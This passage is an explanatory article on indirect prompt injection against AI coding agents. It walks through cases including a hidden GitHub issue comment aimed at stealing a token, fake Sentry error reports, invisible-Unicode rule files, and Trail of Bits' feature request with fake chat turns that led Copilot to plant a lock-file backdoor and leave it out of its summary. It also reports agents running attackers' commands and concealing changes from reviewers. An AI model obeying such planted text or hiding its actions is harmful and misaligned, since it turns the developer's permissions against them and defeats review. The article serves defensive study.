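# Hijacking AI coding and email agents through instructions hidden in what they read

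## How an agent turns text into actions

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools, in a loop, with limited human input. A coding agent reads and changes code and can usually run commands on a computer. An email agent reads a mailbox and can usually send from it. Both read a lot of text written by other people, such as bug reports, web pages and incoming messages. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in such text in the hope that someone else's agent will follow them. If it does, the attacker can use whatever the agent has access to, which may include private files, accounts and passwords.

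The attack exploits the ordinary working of an agent and needs no bug in the software around it.

### One ordinary run

Suppose a developer maintains an open-source calendar program. Someone files an issue (a bug report or feature request on a code-hosting site such as GitHub) to report that events on 29 February vanish. The developer tells a coding agent to read the issue and fix the bug.

The next steps vary slightly between products. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes them for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt containing a list of available tools, general instructions for the model, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing guidance from the user, the current working directory and, at the end, the developer's request. All the text the model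 has before it at a given moment is called its context. The software converts this text into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and the model produces new tokens that continue the sequence.

The output often begins with reasoning text, in which the model works out what to do. Here the model might write that it should start with the issue and that the fault is probably in the date module. It then writes a tool call, a structured request to run a command, open a file or fetch a page. The model only produces text in an agreed format. The surrounding software carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model.

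The first call fetches the issue, and later calls open the date module, edit it, and run the tests. One test fails, so the model writes more reasoning text and edits the file again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the developer instead of calling a tool. According to Bolin, a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged. The text of the issue is therefore still in the prompt forty steps later.

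The pattern has a standard formulation from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who described it as a cycle of thought, action and observation. At step $t$ the agent has a context made of everything it has observed and done so far,

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ that picks the next action given that context. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of possible actions $\mathcal{A}$ by adding the space of language $\mathcal{L}$. An ordinary action touches the outside world and brings back an observation. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ drawn from $\mathcal{L}$ does neither. Its only effect is to lengthen the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

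Yao and colleagues prompted a model in this way, with one or two worked examples, and it beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and 10 on a simulated shopping site. The thoughts help because the policy conditions on them. But the policy also conditions on the observations and everything else in $c_t$, all through the same input, and $\pi$ has no separate argument for instructions from the person the agent works for.

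The loop also makes the agent harder to guard than a plain chatbot. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a model that takes one input and returns one output needs a filter at each end. An agent, however, repeatedly takes in outside text while it works, and acts between these inputs.

### Roles are labels in one stream of text

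Developers try to tell a language model where each stretch of text comes from by attaching a role to it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes five roles, each with its own intended authority.

| Role | In the calendar run | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Standing rules from the agent's supplier | Follow it above any user message |
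| User | The developer's request to fix the bug | Follow it within the system's rules |
| Reasoning | The model's notes on where the fault lies | Trust it and act on its conclusions |
| Assistant | The model's messages to the developer | Accept it as its own output and continue from it |
| Tool | The issue, the source files, the test results | Use the information, obey nothing in it |

Companies differ somewhat in how they rank instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, adds a role for the developer of an application, ranked between system and user. It puts fixed "root" rules above all messages and overridable defaults, or "guidelines", below the user. Tool messages, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages rank last and have no authority. This is compatible with the table, which treats the model's reasoning and assistant text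 as trusted. A plan that the model wrote gives it no new permissions, but an agent that doubted its own plan at every step would never finish a task.

Under OpenAI's rules, tool output ranks lowest, and the model should ignore instructions in it unless someone with authority has delegated some of that authority to the text. A developer who writes "fix the bug in this issue" has done roughly that. The issue describes what is broken, how to reproduce it and perhaps what the program should do instead, and the agent has to act on all of this to fix the bug. Developers rarely say how far this delegation extends.

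The supplier's software puts a short label around each stretch of text and joins all the stretches into one sequence of tokens. OpenAI has the application set the role, never the model, so a stranger who files an issue cannot make it arrive with a user label. But the label is only a few tokens in the sequence, and the model has to learn in training to treat text with a user label differently from text with a tool label. It learns this imperfectly. Ye and colleagues found that models tend to judge the source of a text by how it sounds, even when the label indicates a different source.

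### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the person typing to the model. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. The dealer has reason to worry about this, but knows that the instructions come from the customer.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the user prompted the model. They showed that an attacker with no access to the system could leave instructions where the model was likely to find them. Their best-known target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. When a user opened a web page with the chatbot in the browser's sidebar, instructions on that page could steer the chatbot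 even if the user could not see them. They also named emails and public code repositories as routes for an attack. The coding tools they had in mind only completed a programmer's code, so an attack could make them suggest bad code, but a person still had to accept it.

They compared a model processing retrieved text to a computer running a program from an unknown source, and that comparison has held up well. They also noticed that the attacker might not have to script the attack in detail, since the model could work out the steps from the goal alone. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on real products but didn't measure how often it would work.

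*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, defines "agent hijacking" as a type of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing harmful actions. By 2026 CAISI was treating "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" as synonyms. It is still useful to distinguish an injection, which is an attempt, from a hijacking, which is a successful one. CAISI's own tests do this in practice by counting an agent as hijacked only if it completes the attacker's task.

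### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

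The compiler was allowed to write to that file for a different purpose, but the user wasn't allowed to write to it at all. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from both the company and whoever was running it, and couldn't specify which authority it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which someone can trick into using authority that they don't have themselves.

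A coding agent fits the description almost exactly, because it holds the developer's permissions and reads the stranger's text. Judging by Bolin's example, a tool call in Codex consists of the tool's name, the arguments and an identifying number. It has no field for whose words led to the request, so software that inspects the call can check whether the agent is allowed to take that kind of action, but can't tell from the call itself who wanted it.

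Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user would give the compiler a key to the debugging file, the company would give it a key to the statistics file, and each write would use its own key. This works for a compiler because a programmer can find the two places in the code where it writes files and assign the right key to each. Nobody can do this inside a language model, because the same process generates every tool call from the entire context.

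### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in name and, at first sight, in nature, so it is natural to hope that engineers will fix it the same way. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a careless web application pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL that changes what the query does, and may even be able to extract or alter the whole database.

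The standard fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a query with blank slots, and the visitor's text goes into a slot as a value. This keeps instructions separate from data, so the database will not execute the text, whatever it contains, and nobody has to recognise malicious input.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A language model does not separate instructions to carry out from data to store or use, as a database does. It predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can tell the model which parts are data, or train it to give instructions priority, but neither method builds the distinction into the model itself. David C calls the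 model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

Somebody may yet build a model with a separate input for data, which would help with part of the problem. But the agent would still have to interpret that data to do its work. A database can store a surname without interpreting it, whereas an agent can't fix a bug without interpreting the issue that describes it. The agent also can't decide what to follow by checking whether a sentence is grammatically a command. "Run the tests with the clock set to 29 February" is a command from a stranger, but it belongs in a good bug report and the agent should probably follow it. A command is illegitimate when the developer would not have wanted it, and no slot in a query can encode that.

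### The same run with a stray sentence

Suppose the last line of the issue is a request for whoever fixes the bug to add a short poem about February to the README, the project's introductory document. The poem is harmless, but the developer did not ask for it.

The agent reads the sentence because it fetches the full text of the issue. The developer could have kept it out by describing the bug in their own words, or by letting the agent see only reports from people they know. A filter might also remove it, but a list of forbidden phrases would not catch a request for a poem, and David C warns against such lists because an attacker can always find another wording.

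The software then appends the issue to the context under the tool label. It can also mark the text as coming from outside, which, according to David C, makes injection harder but does not rule it out.

Next the model writes its reasoning text. It may note that the poem has nothing to do with leap days and ignore it. Or it may list the poem as the last item of its plan, which moves the request from text the model should not obey into text it should act on. Training models to rank instructions by their source is meant to prevent this step. OpenAI also wants the model to check with the user when the origin of an instruction is unclear, but only before actions that could have serious consequences. Writing a poem has none, so a model could follow that rule and still write it.

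If the model does emit a tool call to edit the README, the surrounding software can still refuse to execute it or ask the developer first. Codex has a sandbox, which limits the folders a command may change and whether it may use the network. These limits hold whatever the model writes, unlike defenses that rely on the model's judgement. They would not stop this edit, because the README is in the project folder, where the agent is supposed to edit files. If the stranger had asked the agent to send a file to an outside server, a block on network access would have stopped it, provided that the request went through Codex's own command tool. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from other providers, which have to enforce their own limits.

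A model that ignores the sentence at first could still act on it later, because the issue remains in the context for every later step. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote a summary, which became the new input. If a poem were included in such a summary, it would appear in the model's own words, with nothing to show that a stranger had asked for it.

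The remaining check is the developer, who can read the proposed change before merging it into the project. A developer who reads it would easily notice a poem about February in the middle of a date fix.

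## How a stranger's text reaches a coding agent

The calendar developer could have read the request for a poem on the issue's web page, where it appeared in ordinary type. Attackers can often put instructions where people are less likely to notice them. A website may show people only part of the text it sends to agents, and agents also read things that people seldom open, such as error logs and long configuration files. These places differ in who can write there, whose agent reads the text, and what a person would see if they looked.

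### Issues and comments

People write GitHub issues, comments and descriptions of pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer can review and merge) in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses symbols to mark headings, links and lists. GitHub converts the Markdown into the page people read, but some of the text doesn't appear there. This includes HTML comments, which are notes between special markers that browsers don't display. Projects often use them for legitimate purposes, such as giving contributors guidance in bug report forms. An agent usually gets the raw Markdown, including these comments.

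Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public project, and the agents that read it mostly belong to the maintainers, who run the project. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI and sorted the agents there by job. Some label new issues and look for duplicates, some review pull requests, some write code, and some run inside a build pipeline, the automated jobs that test and publish code. An agent that labels issues typically starts when an issue arrives, so it may act on the text before a maintainer sees it.

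One of the attacks they found is issue #28575, opened on 29 July 2026 in google-gemini/gemini-cli, the public repository of Google's command-line coding agent. The web page shows a bug report about a crash at startup when an API key contains special characters. The raw text also contains an HTML comment addressed to the agent that the project uses to spot duplicate issues. In the comment, the attacker posed as the system's operators, invented a maintenance mode, and told the agent that its only task was to verify the system's integrity by running a command. The command would have copied the job's GitHub access token, a credential that lets its holder act on the repository, to a place where a later step might print or post it, under a name that looked like the agent's normal output.

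A maintainer could have read that whole page and found nothing wrong with it. The attacker had also researched the project. The hidden comment named the actual tool that the agent uses to run commands, and Nakibly and Babo point out that such names appear only in the files that define the project's automated jobs.

They do not report that the project's own agent obeyed. When they replayed the issue to five 2026 models with simulated tools, none carried out the command. That is mildly reassuring, but each model gave only one response, and the test prompts only approximated those the attacked projects use. The issue's text was still online on 10 November 2026. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can come across an attack months after the maintainers closed the issue.

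An author can also hide text by setting it in the colour of the page or at a size of zero. GitHub strips some of the styling this needs, but package registries and documentation sites often display the same README with the styling left in. Another method uses invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. A run of these characters can spell out a message. In practice, people seem to use the simplest method, HTML comments. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text directed at AI in the READMEs of 107 repositories, most of it harmless, and 105 of them used HTML comments. Only one used invisible characters, although security researchers have written a lot about them.

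An attacker can also use an issue to request something less conspicuous than a credential. The security firm Trail of Bits used a feature request to plant a backdoor, as described step by step in the next section.

### Error reports

Sentry collects error reports from running software. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a description of the crash. The page therefore has to contain a key that can be used to send reports but not to read them. Sentry documents this key as safe to publish, which was reasonable as long as people read the reports, because a stranger who sent false ones would waste some of a developer's time.

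Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes what changes when a coding agent reads the reports instead, an attack Tenet calls "agentjacking". The attacker finds the key in a website's code and sends Sentry an invented error. The report includes instructions to run a software package that the attacker controls, written to look like Sentry's own advice on resolving errors. When a developer later asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, finds the advice and runs the package with the developer's permissions. The attacker can then reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

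The agent receives the text as tool output. That label is accurate, because Sentry's tool returned the text, but it identifies only the service that delivered the text and doesn't show that a stranger wrote it. TechSpective (2026), introducing an interview with Tenet's Barak Sternberg, observed that the attacker never touches the agent, only a tool the agent already trusts.

Tenet's attack does not depend on hiding anything, because developers hand error reports to an agent so that they don't have to open them. A developer who did open the error could presumably read the false advice, and might wonder why a crash in a web page required a new package.

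Tenet found 2,388 organisations with a usable public key. It also says that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled testing, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the test code was harmless and only confirmed that the attack worked. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

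Multiplying these numbers together would be a mistake. The 2,388 are organisations to which anybody could send a false error report, and some may have no agent reading the reports. Muncaster gives neither the number of attempts behind the 85% nor a breakdown by agent, and the figure comes from a company that sells security for agents. Unlike most demonstrations, the tests do establish that the attack worked on real products in use at real companies.

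Muncaster and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* both report that agents ran the code even after being told to ignore untrusted data. One likely reason is that this instruction only helps if the agent can tell which data is untrusted, and this text appeared to come from Sentry.

Hackread reports that Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June and that Sentry added a content filter. According to CPO Magazine, Sentry also replied that the root cause is not technically fixable. That seems fair for Sentry's side, because a service that accepts error reports from strangers' browsers cannot check that a crash really happened, and attackers can reword their reports to get past a content filter. The same weakness would affect any service that takes text from the public and passes it to an agent, such as a customer support desk.

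### Instruction files

An instruction file is a file in a repository that a coding agent loads as guidance from the project. Common names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Cursor, an AI code editor, has its own "rules" files. An instruction file might specify how to name variables or which tests the agent should run before finishing.

A model that ranked its instructions perfectly would give no authority to text in an issue or an error report. Such ranking doesn't help with an instruction file, because the agent is supposed to obey it. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, whose names they withheld, and found that all eight accept rule files from the folder they work in, seven of them without notifying the user. Agents that took in text from the web always gave the user some sign of it. Lee and colleagues class an attack through a rule file as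 direct injection, because the software inserts the file's text into every request. The injection is really indirect, since the attacker and the user are still different people, but the model has even less chance of telling the attacker's instructions from the user's.

Maintainers write most instruction files, but a contributor can propose a change to one in a pull request, and some build pipelines load the proposed version before anyone merges it. Developers also copy instruction files from public collections.

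Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, demonstrated an attack that works through a copied file. His company, Pillar Security, called it the Rules File Backdoor. His team wrote a rule file that looked like harmless advice on making web pages but contained further instructions in invisible Unicode characters. The hidden instructions told the model to insert a script from an attacker's website, gave a security reason for doing so, and told it not to mention the change. When the team asked Cursor for a simple web page, Cursor included the script and did not mention it in its reply.

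The invisible characters also did not show up in GitHub pull requests, so the usual review would have missed them. Once a project accepts such a file, the file affects every team member's later sessions, and it often remains in the copy when somebody copies the repository to start a new project.

At first, neither supplier accepted that this was its problem. Cursor replied in March 2025 that the risk was the user's responsibility, and didn't change its position after Pillar sent more details. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing the code that Copilot, its AI coding assistant, suggests. On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its website would display a warning on any file containing hidden Unicode text. The warning helps against Karliner's attack only if someone opens the file on the website. It would not have helped with issue #28575, where the attacker used an ordinary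 HTML comment.

Karliner's demonstration gives no success rate, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured one in *Your AI, My Shell*, using a test framework called AIShellJack. They took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a matching codebase. They then inserted 314 different payloads, or pieces of text meant to steer the agent, into the rule files. The payloads covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. For each test, the framework opened the project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, asked the agent to tidy up the code according to the rules, and recorded which commands the agent ran.

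In Cursor's automatic mode, which picks a model for the user, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the codebase. On one of the codebases Liu and colleagues also compared editors and models:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic choice | 83.4% | not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Gemini was more vulnerable than the other named model in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot. So the success rate depends on the editor as well as the model, perhaps on how the editor presents the rule file or what it tells the model about running commands. Liu and colleagues argue in a later article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), that the results reveal "a fundamental architectural flaw". That may well be true, but a gap of 36 percentage points between two editors running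 the same model suggests that suppliers can reduce how often attacks succeed.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues set both editors to run every command without asking for approval, which they say many developers do. They ran each test once and counted a success when the agent ran the attacker's command, even if the command didn't finish. In a random sample of 339 results that they checked by hand, the agent had carried out the whole action in 89.6% of the successes. The products date from mid-2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models.

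Two of their smaller findings have probably held up better. First, most payloads described an action in ordinary words, and the agent worked out the command itself, much as Greshake and colleagues had expected. Second, in a test with 20 of the payloads, the attacker's wording affected success far more than the developer's. Between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded however the developer worded the request, even when it didn't mention the rule file. The standard payload presented the command as a compulsory first step and gave a weak technical excuse for it. Slight rewording left success at 17 or 19 out of 20, but removing most of this framing cut it to one or none.

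Attackers have used this route outside the laboratory. According to *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, a self-spreading program left the same traces in more than 100 repositories in June 2026. One malicious change added settings or rule files for Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini agent. At least one of the other repositories was an official Microsoft project, which the attacker entered with a contributor's stolen access token. With such a token, an attacker doesn't need to get a pull request past a reviewer.

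### Ordinary setup steps

Unlike an issue, a repository's README is written by the maintainers and read by visitors' agents, for example when a developer asks an agent to install a library. An attack through an established project's README requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. This is rare, but Nakibly and Babo found a README in which the lead developer had hidden an encoded instruction for any language model that read it to buy a particular token. Attackers may more often set up a new repository for the purpose and wait for visitors, although Nakibly and Babo found no hidden attack in the READMEs of 250,000 newly created repositories.

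Their method could not have found the attack that 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, demonstrated in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes it. A developer has Claude Code work on an unfamiliar repository, and the agent follows the normal-looking setup instructions in the README. The software fails on first use, and the error message includes an initialisation command to run. The agent runs it, which starts a script that fetches attacker-controlled text from the internet and executes it. In the demonstration, this opened a connection through which the attacker could run commands on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions.

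The payload isn't in the repository until the script fetches it, and The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* says that scanners, code reviewers and the agent all miss it for that reason. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reports that the repository contains no malicious instructions or code at all, but it does contain the script, and someone who traced the initialisation command that far would find a program that downloads text and runs it. Few people would trace it, and an agent that judges a command by its wording has no reason to. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute, and that developers treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever their AI tool recommends.

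A person who followed the same README would have opened the same connection, but might have stopped before that point. An agent that hits the error reads the suggested fix and applies it in the middle of a long run, and the developer may never see the message. The attacker's instructions also don't conflict with the developer's. The developer wanted the software working and the README gives steps for that, so a model could reasonably treat the README as having the developer's authority.

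Lee and colleagues found that file names in a repository can also deliver an injection when an agent lists a folder. In three of their eight agents, a file's contents could enter the context without any action by the user. They also note that developers build on other people's modules, so a trustworthy project can include an untrustworthy one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the AI Now Institute reported in July 2026 that text inside third-party code could get Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program when the user had only asked them to review that code.

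### What removing hidden text would stop

An obvious defence is to give the agent only the text that a person would see. Nakibly and Babo tried this on the 43 attacks they had found in issues and pull requests. One of their five models followed some of the attacks in the raw text, but no model followed any once the HTML comments were removed. This confirms that the hidden text caused the behaviour. Because they had looked only for hidden attacks, the result doesn't show how agents would treat an injection in plain view.

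The other cases help to fill that gap.

| Route | Who can write there | Whose agent reads it | What a person sees | If hidden text is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | Mostly the maintainers' | The page without its hidden parts | Attacks like #28575 fail; visible requests still arrive |
| Error reports | Anyone who finds the public key | The developer's | An error with plausible advice, if anyone opens it | The route survives |
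| Instruction files | Maintainers, contributors whose changes they accept, and publishers of shared files | That of everyone who works in the project | The file without its invisible characters | The Rules File Backdoor fails; plainly worded payloads such as AIShellJack's survive |
| README and setup steps | The repository's owner | Visitors' | Normal instructions | The route survives |

The filter closes none of these routes completely, and it has no effect on two of them. It would still be worth having where strangers' issues reach an agent automatically, because hidden attacks have turned up there. But most of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found came from projects passing notes to their own agents, and a filter that deleted all of it would break those projects' tools. They suggest deleting only the text hidden by outsiders and keeping what the project's own members and programs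 hide.

The wording of an injected instruction can make it look suspicious, whether the text is hidden or visible. The hidden comment in issue #28575 contains an order unrelated to the bug, along with an announcement of a special mode. AIShellJack's payloads are visible, but they also contain an order to run an unrelated command before any other work. A person who read either would probably be suspicious, and a model can learn to be. By contrast, the false advice in Tenet's error report and the steps in 0DIN's README look like routine documentation for the task the agent is doing.

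Hiding text probably encourages cruder wording, because an attacker who expects no human reader can be as blunt as the model will accept. Visible text has to get past any person who reads it, so a careful attacker will make it sound like documentation, which also gives the agent a better reason to follow it. If suppliers delete hidden text everywhere, some attackers will presumably switch to this style, and a filter for suspicious wording would then find little. For example, 0DIN's repository included an instruction to run an initialisation command, as thousands of honest projects do, and the dangerous part was in what the command fetched.

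## How a feature request can plant a backdoor

In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits got GitHub's Copilot coding agent to put a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to control a program, into a small web application. The attack started with an issue asking for Spanish and French versions of the site. The firm's *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* explains the result and each design choice, so readers can see which parts of the attack depended on the model and which depended on the people around it.

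Copilot coding agent, which GitHub now calls Copilot cloud agent, runs on GitHub's servers. When a maintainer assigns it an issue, it writes the code and opens a pull request.

### From the issue to the running backdoor

As the target, Trail of Bits wrote a simple tool for choosing a security vendor. The issue contained praise for the tool, regret that it was only in English, and a request for the two extra languages. Its raw text also contained a second set of instructions, which GitHub's page did not display.

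Once assigned to the issue, Copilot installed a translation library and wrote the code for the new languages. While installing the library, it followed the hidden instructions and ran a script that the attacker had put online. The script changed the project's lock file, a generated list of the exact version and download address of every package the program depends on. One address now led to the attacker's altered copy of a legitimate package. Copilot then opened a pull request that added Spanish and French but didn't mention the script.

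After the merge, anyone who installed the application also installed the altered package. The package checked each incoming web request for a particular header, a line of technical information sent with the request, and ran whatever command the header contained. Trail of Bits used this backdoor to read the list of user accounts on the machine running the application.

| Step | What the attacker needed | What the maintainer saw | What would have broken the chain |
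|---|---|---|---|
| Filing the issue | A GitHub account and a project that takes issues from strangers | A polite request for two languages | Closing issues to strangers, or removing the undisplayed text |
| Assigning it | A maintainer who wanted the feature and used Copilot | The same page | A new issue in the maintainer's own words |
| Writing the code | A model that followed the hidden text, and a script at an address the agent could reach | Progress notes about a translation library | A model that ignored the text, or a block on that address |
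| Opening the pull request | A good reason for the lock file to change | Working translations and one wrong address among generated lines | Checking the addresses, or rebuilding the lock file from scratch |
| Merging and deploying | The maintainer's approval | A site in three languages | A build that takes packages only from the project's usual source |

The attack needed every step to work, and two of the steps were human decisions. Trail of Bits owned the repository and made both decisions itself, so the demonstration doesn't test whether an independent maintainer would have merged the change. The public issue and pull request show that the attack worked at least once, but Trail of Bits published no success rate, so nobody outside the firm can tell how many attempts it took.

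### Why the attacker asked for translations

Trail of Bits decided where to put the backdoor before it decided what feature to request. It chose the lock file because it believes programmers rarely review changes to such files and even more rarely check each address in them. It gives no data for this, but the claim fits the file's purpose, since a tool writes it and other tools read it. A lock file that changed for no reason might still attract attention, so Trail of Bits asked for a feature that required a new package, which was adding languages to a website.

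A feature request gives the attacker more freedom than a bug report to choose what the agent will have to change. A bug report could have carried the same hidden text to the agent through the same form, but many bugs need only a few changed lines, and a maintainer might wonder why a fix for a misspelled heading added a new package.

Trail of Bits next had to get the model to follow the hidden instructions. It first used another issue to ask the agent how its context was laid out. The answer suggested that the issue's title and description arrived between markers, probably inside a user message, whereas the issue in the calendar example came back from a tool call. If Trail of Bits is right, the stranger's text was labeled as the user's, and even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly by role would have had little basis for rejecting it.

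The markers were also ordinary text, so an attacker could write more of them. The hidden part of the issue imitated an interruption in the chat, in which a supposed user added requirements and a supposed assistant agreed to them. Trail of Bits included the agreement because a model is less likely to refuse something it appears to have already accepted. The company first tried the method on Copilot Chat, GitHub's chatbot, with a harmless instruction about how to list security vendors. When asked for such a list, the chatbot named Trail of Bits ten times.

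The attacker also left Copilot very little to do. Copilot was already installing a package and only had to run one extra command. The script supplied the backdoor and edited the lock file. A model that has to carry out a long malicious plan has more chances to make a mistake or detect the plan's purpose.

Finally, the hidden text presented the script as a security measure that would protect the user but would fail if anyone found out about it. This supposed need for secrecy gave the agent an innocent reason to leave the script out of its plans and summaries. Liu and colleagues' tests on rule files suggest that this sort of framing matters a great deal.

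The agent's firewall did not stop the script, because Trail of Bits stored it on GitHub's own file-hosting service, which the firewall allowed.

### Why a reviewer could miss it

Code review works best when the fault is visible in the changed lines, but here the malicious code was never in the repository. The pull request contained only the address of a package, and to find the backdoor a reviewer would have had to download that package and compare it with the original. A reviewer who ran the application would have seen it work in three languages, as requested.

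Reviewers also rely on the author's description of a change, and here the author was the hijacked agent. Its description was accurate but incomplete. GitHub's log of the agent's session probably included the command that fetched the script, but a maintainer has little reason to read a long log when the pull request looks right.

People are sometimes suspicious of a new contributor who changes a download address, because that person might have something to gain. A maintainer who assigns a task to Copilot doesn't have that reason for suspicion, having chosen the task and knowing that Copilot has no personal interest in the project. In *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible*, Zhade (2025), writing for GitHub, asks whether the order comes from the person who filed the issue or the maintainer who assigned Copilot to it. In the Trail of Bits case it came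 from both, and the maintainer saw only part of what the agent had been asked to do.

Reviewers could defend against this change fairly easily by using a program to compare every address in a lock file with a list of approved sources. This is more reliable than asking a person to read hundreds of similar lines. The check would not help if the attacker put the backdoor in the application's own code.

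### An issue that changes after the maintainer has read it

A careful maintainer could have found Trail of Bits' hidden text by reading the raw issue. *Copilot or Coconspirator*, by Adnan Khan, describes an attack from three months earlier that this precaution would not have stopped. GitHub released a public preview of the agent on 19 May 2025, and Khan reported the problem two days later.

In Khan's version, the attacker files a genuine feature request. As soon as a maintainer assigns it to Copilot, the attacker edits the issue to add instructions, and Copilot reads the edited text. The attacker then restores the original and deletes the record of the edit. The security firm BoostSecurity found the same flaw independently. Its *Split-Second Side Doors* puts the gap between assignment and reading at about three seconds, which is long enough for a script watching the issue to make the edit.

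Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the system checks one version of something and uses another. In his test, Khan requested a document about human-friendly software development and put the extra instructions in the address of a link. The link was not essential to the attack. Khan distinguishes text that most people wouldn't check from text that nobody could have checked, and the edit put his instructions in the second group.

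His attack also avoided the final review. The added instructions told Copilot to create a workflow file, which defines an automated job in the build pipeline. GitHub already required a maintainer to approve any job that Copilot triggered, but not jobs triggered by other people. An attacker could therefore start the new job, with access to the repository's secrets, by opening a pull request against the branch where Copilot was working. The maintainer only had to assign Copilot a reasonable request, and nobody had to merge anything.

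| | Trail of Bits | Khan |
|---|---|---|
| When the instructions were in the issue | From the start, undisplayed | For a few seconds after assignment |
| Could the maintainer have found them before assigning it? | Yes, in the raw text | No |
| What the agent added | A wrong address in a lock file | A job in the build pipeline |
| Did a maintainer have to merge it? | Yes | No |

GitHub addressed the most serious part within about two days of Khan's report by stopping outsiders from triggering such jobs. It closed the gap between assignment and reading in July 2025, and it paid Khan a bounty. Khan is withholding the details of a second report to GitHub because the problem was still there when he tested it on 2 December 2025.

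The general remedy is to tie a person's approval to the exact version they saw. BoostSecurity had found a similar flaw in an Nvidia bot that copied outsiders' code into a trusted branch when a maintainer commented that it was fine to test. Nvidia fixed it by having the maintainer name the saved version in the comment. Tying approval to a version also protects an issue from late edits, but it wouldn't have stopped Trail of Bits' attack, because the hidden instructions were already in the version the maintainer approved.

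### A secret reward in a Discord game

Nakibly and Babo found a real-world attempt at this kind of backdoor, with much smaller stakes, in the repository of Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord. When players ask the bot for a new feature, it files the request as a GitHub issue, and the owner has a coding agent implement it.

Issue #21, dated 10 September 2026, is a request for a new command. Its hidden text adds that the game should award the requester a million points whenever anyone uses the command. The text also instructs the agent to keep the award secret during review, because it is a surprise, and suggests disguising the requester's name in the code.

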